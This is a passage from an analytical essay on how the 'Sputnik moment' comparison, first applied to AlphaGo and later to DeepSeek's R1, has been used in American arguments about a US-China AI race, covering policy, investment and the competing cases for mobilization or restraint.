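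State-linked investors have nevertheless become prominent. By the time Ding wrote in 2018, funds set up by local governments and state-owned companies had put more than $1 billion into Chinese start-ups, and over the previous two years they had shifted much of their investment towards health care and AI. In 2025 investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals, according to *'Chinese companies are born to make money'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The number of deals doesn't measure how much of the money was theirs, but it shows that the state stayed in the market while private investors were pulling back.

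In the November 2026 interview that Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, Lee instead emphasizes commercial motives, saying that Chinese AI companies are "venture funded just like the American companies" and mainly aim to make money. This is compatible with the fever he described in 2018, since investors can get excited about profits, but it makes the fever look less like a national mobilization. People who invest for profit leave when they expect losses, and Ding had warned in 2018 that speculation might end in a bust. This evidence suggests that the government's commitment to AI has lasted longer than investors' enthusiasm. But the companies have not collapsed, and Lee estimates that China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only six to twelve months behind those of some of the biggest American companies.

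## How the comparison is used in arguments about a US–China AI race

Within days of the 2017 plan's release, American writers were using AlphaGo to contrast China with the United States. The *New York Times* had called Lee Sedol's defeat "a sort of Sputnik moment". Axios dropped "a sort of" and ran the headline "China declares AI war with U.S.", though the plan contains no such declaration. The article was partly about money. The US government had spent about $1 billion a year on unclassified AI research in 2015 and 2016, and the Trump administration was trying to cut science funding. On 24 July Jack Clark, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, drew the same contrast in his newsletter, *Import AI Issue 52* (Clark, 2017), and wrote without qualification that AlphaGo "was China's Sputnik moment".

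Other details changed as the story spread. The *New York Times* had cited two professors as government advisers. Two weeks later, The Verge's *China and the US are battling* (2017) described them as having "helped shape" the plan. It also quoted an analyst at the research firm Gartner who called AI "a two-horse race between China and the US".

Later that year, Gregory Allen, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, built a policy argument on the comparison in *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*. He reasoned that Sputnik had frightened Americans because it showed them that rocketry was a critical technology and that they were behind in it. He thought the Seoul match had shown China the same about AI. Americans had received no such shock because they were still ahead, and he feared that if they waited for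 one, it would come too late. He called for an immediate "surge of focus and funding". He also overstated the threat by writing that China had announced it would lead the world in AI by 2025, when its plan for that year was to lead in some technologies.

Lee's book then brought the comparison to a wider public. Newsweek (2019) retold his account of the Ke Jie match "with most of China watching", which is very unlikely given the ban on live coverage. Lee had described excitement among his colleagues in the technology business, and the magazine concluded directly from this that "the AI race was on".

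### From Sputnik to Apollo and the Manhattan Project

In Congress, comparisons to the space race are easier to find than references to AlphaGo. Time reported that in July 2023 Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that "AI is China's Apollo project". He said China was spending three times more than the United States on AI and pressed the Pentagon to centralize its data and retrain its workforce. Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal the year before, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the race narrative by the journalist Yi-Ling Liu.

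Apollo is a stronger comparison than Sputnik because an Apollo project requires a government to choose one goal and fund it, while a Sputnik moment only requires a foreign success to surprise a country. Rogier Creemers found a long list of aims in China's 2017 plan rather than one goal.

Others have used the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, as the comparison instead. Liu cites a *New Yorker* report that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most mental tasks. One official later decided that the story was a sales pitch. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the United States set up a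 "Manhattan Project-like program" of its own to acquire AGI. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman discuss the recommendation in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They thought that such ideas were gaining influence but had not yet changed military or industrial policy much.

The broader fear of China had more effect on spending. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that China's plans and progress "should concern all Americans" and called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In January 2026 the former White House official Matt Pottinger gave the House Foreign Affairs Committee testimony titled *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026).

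### Lee's forecast

Lee used the comparison to introduce a forecast. In *AI Superpowers* he argued that researchers had already made the major discovery, deep learning, and that the important work now was applying it. He expected the advantage to shift from countries with the best scientists to those with the most data, the most aggressive entrepreneurs and the most helpful governments. He concluded that China would soon match or overtake the United States.

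Lee scored the balance of capabilities in self-driving vehicles and other autonomous machines in 2018 at 90 to 10 in America's favour, and expected it to be even within five years. In machine perception, such as face recognition, he expected China's lead to grow from 60–40 to 80–20. In AI for business, he expected the Americans to stay ahead, 70 to 30. These scores are Lee's judgements, so nobody can check them exactly. They also depend little on AlphaGo, because China would have had the data and the entrepreneurs even without the Seoul match.

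Later events have weakened the premise about discovery the most. American companies led the development of large language models after the book came out. In the November 2026 interview that Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, Lee said it was "valid" to doubt China's ability to make a breakthrough and that the United States is "way ahead on that".

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Lee's forecast, though, was mostly about how AI would be used. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom Liu quotes, sees Chinese developers competing on "efficiency, adoption, and physical integration", which is where Lee expected them to do well. The Chinese government's AI+ Initiative likewise aims to spread AI through the economy. This is evidence of effort in the direction Lee predicted,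 but it doesn't show how widely AI has been adopted. Judging his forecast would require figures for how much each economy gains from AI.

### Mobilize or hold back?

People have drawn opposite lessons from the AlphaGo story. Allen concluded that because China had mobilized, America must too. Others have concluded that American displays and strategy papers provoke China to mobilize, so restraint, or at least less publicity, might slow a race.

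Americans would have had to decide how to respond to China's 2017 plan even if AlphaGo had no effect on it, so the case for mobilizing does not depend on why China acted. It does require that the two countries want the same prize, that more American effort would change who wins it, and that the winner's lead would last. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, disputes the last assumption, arguing that a lead rivals can close in months is worth little. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that even a temporary lead would help, since America could use part of it to make AI safe. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps also argues for speed, proposing that faster development of AGI could make relations between the powers more stable.

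In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The plan also assumes that Washington would use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. Katzke and Futerman think racing is self-defeating. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power, which is the reason for racing, a rival about to lose has a strong reason to start a war.

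The case for restraint depends much more on what caused the 2017 plan. It requires that Chinese leaders acted because of something Americans did, and that they were unlikely to find the same reasons elsewhere soon. Allen himself supplied some of the evidence. *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future*, which he wrote with Elsa Kania, lists what the Chinese plan shared with the Obama administration's reports, including more long-term research money and closer work between government and technology companies. But AI 2.0 predated both the Seoul match and those reports. If the moderate version of Lee's claim is right, American restraint in 2016 might have delayed the plan or lowered its rank, but would not have prevented Chinese work on AI.

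Keeping AI advances quiet is also hard. Scientists usually publish their methods, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo's before the match, and companies have to show their products to sell them. Secrecy also differs from restraint, because a government that holds back to reassure a rival has to let the rival see it, while secrecy may make the rival fear the worst. Rendall and his co-authors list uncertainty about the balance of power among the ways a race could lead to war. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that visible restraint serves American interests, because a preventive war with a near-equal rival would be extremely damaging to the United States.

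American chip restrictions are a better example of provocation than AlphaGo's matches. In October 2022 the Biden administration cut China off from advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and in 2025 Xi Jinping called for an "independent, controllable" Chinese system of AI hardware and software. Even here, the cause of China's response is uncertain. The 2017 plan had already listed high-end chips as a weakness, and Lee argues that Chinese companies build models that need less computing power mainly because they are frugal by habit.

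The American models of 2026 may provide a better test than AlphaGo, but it is too early to judge. The 2017 plan came sixteen months after the Seoul match. At the same pace, a Chinese plan prompted by an American model from spring 2026 would appear in summer 2027.

### DeepSeek as America's Sputnik moment

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones and, according to the company, needed much less computing power to train. Six days later the American investor Marc Andreessen reversed the comparison, writing on X that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment", this time for the United States. Andreessen already opposed AI safety regulation and had argued in an essay that the greatest risk from AI was Chinese global dominance.

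The Sputnik comparison fits DeepSeek better than it fits AlphaGo in that a rival power again surprised the United States. It fits worse in that Sputnik belonged to the Soviet state, whereas DeepSeek was a private company that let anyone download its model.

President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on 20 January, the same day R1 came out, so R1 cannot have been the reason. A new order, meant to strengthen American leadership in AI, followed on 23 January, three days before Andreessen's post. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, then cited R1 as proof that revoking the old order had been right. Stewart McClure had used Sputnik in much the same way to promote his education bill, though that bill had not yet passed.

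Over the next few months the argument served several purposes. In February Vice-President Vance warned a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry. In March OpenAI told the government in a submission that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". By Liu's account, OpenAI invoked China in every policy proposal in that submission. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which never became law. In June a bipartisan group introduced a bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, opened a hearing by saying "We are in a new Cold War", according to AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*.

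Congress responded to Sputnik by funding science teaching and creating NASA, whereas the main American response to R1 was to remove rules, or try to. Abiri calls the belief behind this, that a country must give up safety oversight to win, the "Regulation Sacrifice". He argues that it fails even as security policy because it makes dangerous capabilities easier for adversaries to obtain. The response was also not consistently hostile to China. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a race.

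By June 2025, the phrase "Sputnik moment" was being used well beyond AI. ChinaFile's *Is China About to Produce the Next ‘Sputnik Moment’?* (2025) asked seven specialists its title question, with quantum computing, biotechnology and flying cars among the candidates.

Chinese state media rejected the comparison. In July 2026 the magazine *Beijing Review* published *Beyond Sputnik* (2026), by Zhong Cheng, and People's Daily Online reprinted it three days later. Zhong objects that "Sputnik moment" carries Cold War assumptions, because it treats a technical advance as a shift in power and so justifies confrontation. He writes that the two Cold War blocs kept their technology to themselves, while DeepSeek shared its model. That is a fair point about R1. His explanation, that Chinese innovation expresses an ancient philosophy of harmony, is much harder to believe, and his own list of Chinese breakthroughs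 includes hypersonic systems, which are hard to call a public good for all humanity. The article is useful as evidence of how Beijing would like foreigners to see Chinese AI, but it offers little evidence of what Chinese planners want from it.

### Is there a race?

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, criticizes the race narrative, arguing that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. In a passage that Rendall and his co-authors quote, he writes that the story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Many of those actors stand to gain through investment or lighter regulation. He thinks the actual race is among American companies.

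His evidence is mostly about what China has not done. In The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke note that China's leaders have not made AGI a national target and that there are no signs of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Most influential policy advisers there doubt that AGI is close. Liu adds that the AI+ Initiative doesn't mention AGI, and that the government has made no concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. The current Five-Year Plan promises only to "explore development paths" for AGI. But Liu and Ó hÉigeartaigh have written a paper together, and Rendall and his co-authors rely on his work, so their agreement should count for less than that of independent researchers.

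It is hard to call the race narrative entirely an American invention, because China has said it wants to lead in AI by 2030, and Liu herself traces American fears of losing to the 2017 plan. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites newer evidence: a trillion-yuan investment in AI and robotics announced by the state-owned Bank of China, reports that China has told its leading AI specialists to avoid travelling to the United States, and a statement by the head of Alibaba that AGI is his company's primary objective.

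Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by a race. China's aim for 2030 shows that it is competing for industrial and scientific leadership, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke accept that such rivalry is inevitable. The aim doesn't show that China is trying to build superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. OpenAI's statement about 2030 doesn't clearly separate the two. The evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim is good, though a government with a secret programme would also keep AGI out of its published plans.

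He and others also worry that the race narrative could bring about a race. Rendall and his co-authors warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans insist that it already is. There is a little direct evidence for this. The China specialist Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens with a line about a race for "global dominance". Liu reports that a Chinese participant there complained that the plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. In Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, Verity Harding, the first global head of policy at AlphaGo's developer, DeepMind, calls the idea of an arms race "a self-fulfilling prophecy".

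Lee now sounds closer to the critics. In November 2026 he said that Chinese companies are "born to make money" and that "it's not so much to win AGI or win the race". He also denied that the government had organized their turn to open models to compete with America. These remarks fit most of the thesis of his 2018 book, in which he described Chinese founders as driven by the market, in contrast to Silicon Valley's talk of missions, and expected their desire for profit to spread AI quickly.

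If companies follow a national aim only while it is profitable, "Sputnik moment" describes the government's plan better than the industry Lee knew firsthand. Lee is an AI entrepreneur, and because Washington restricts what Chinese companies can buy, he has good reason to present them as ordinary businesses.
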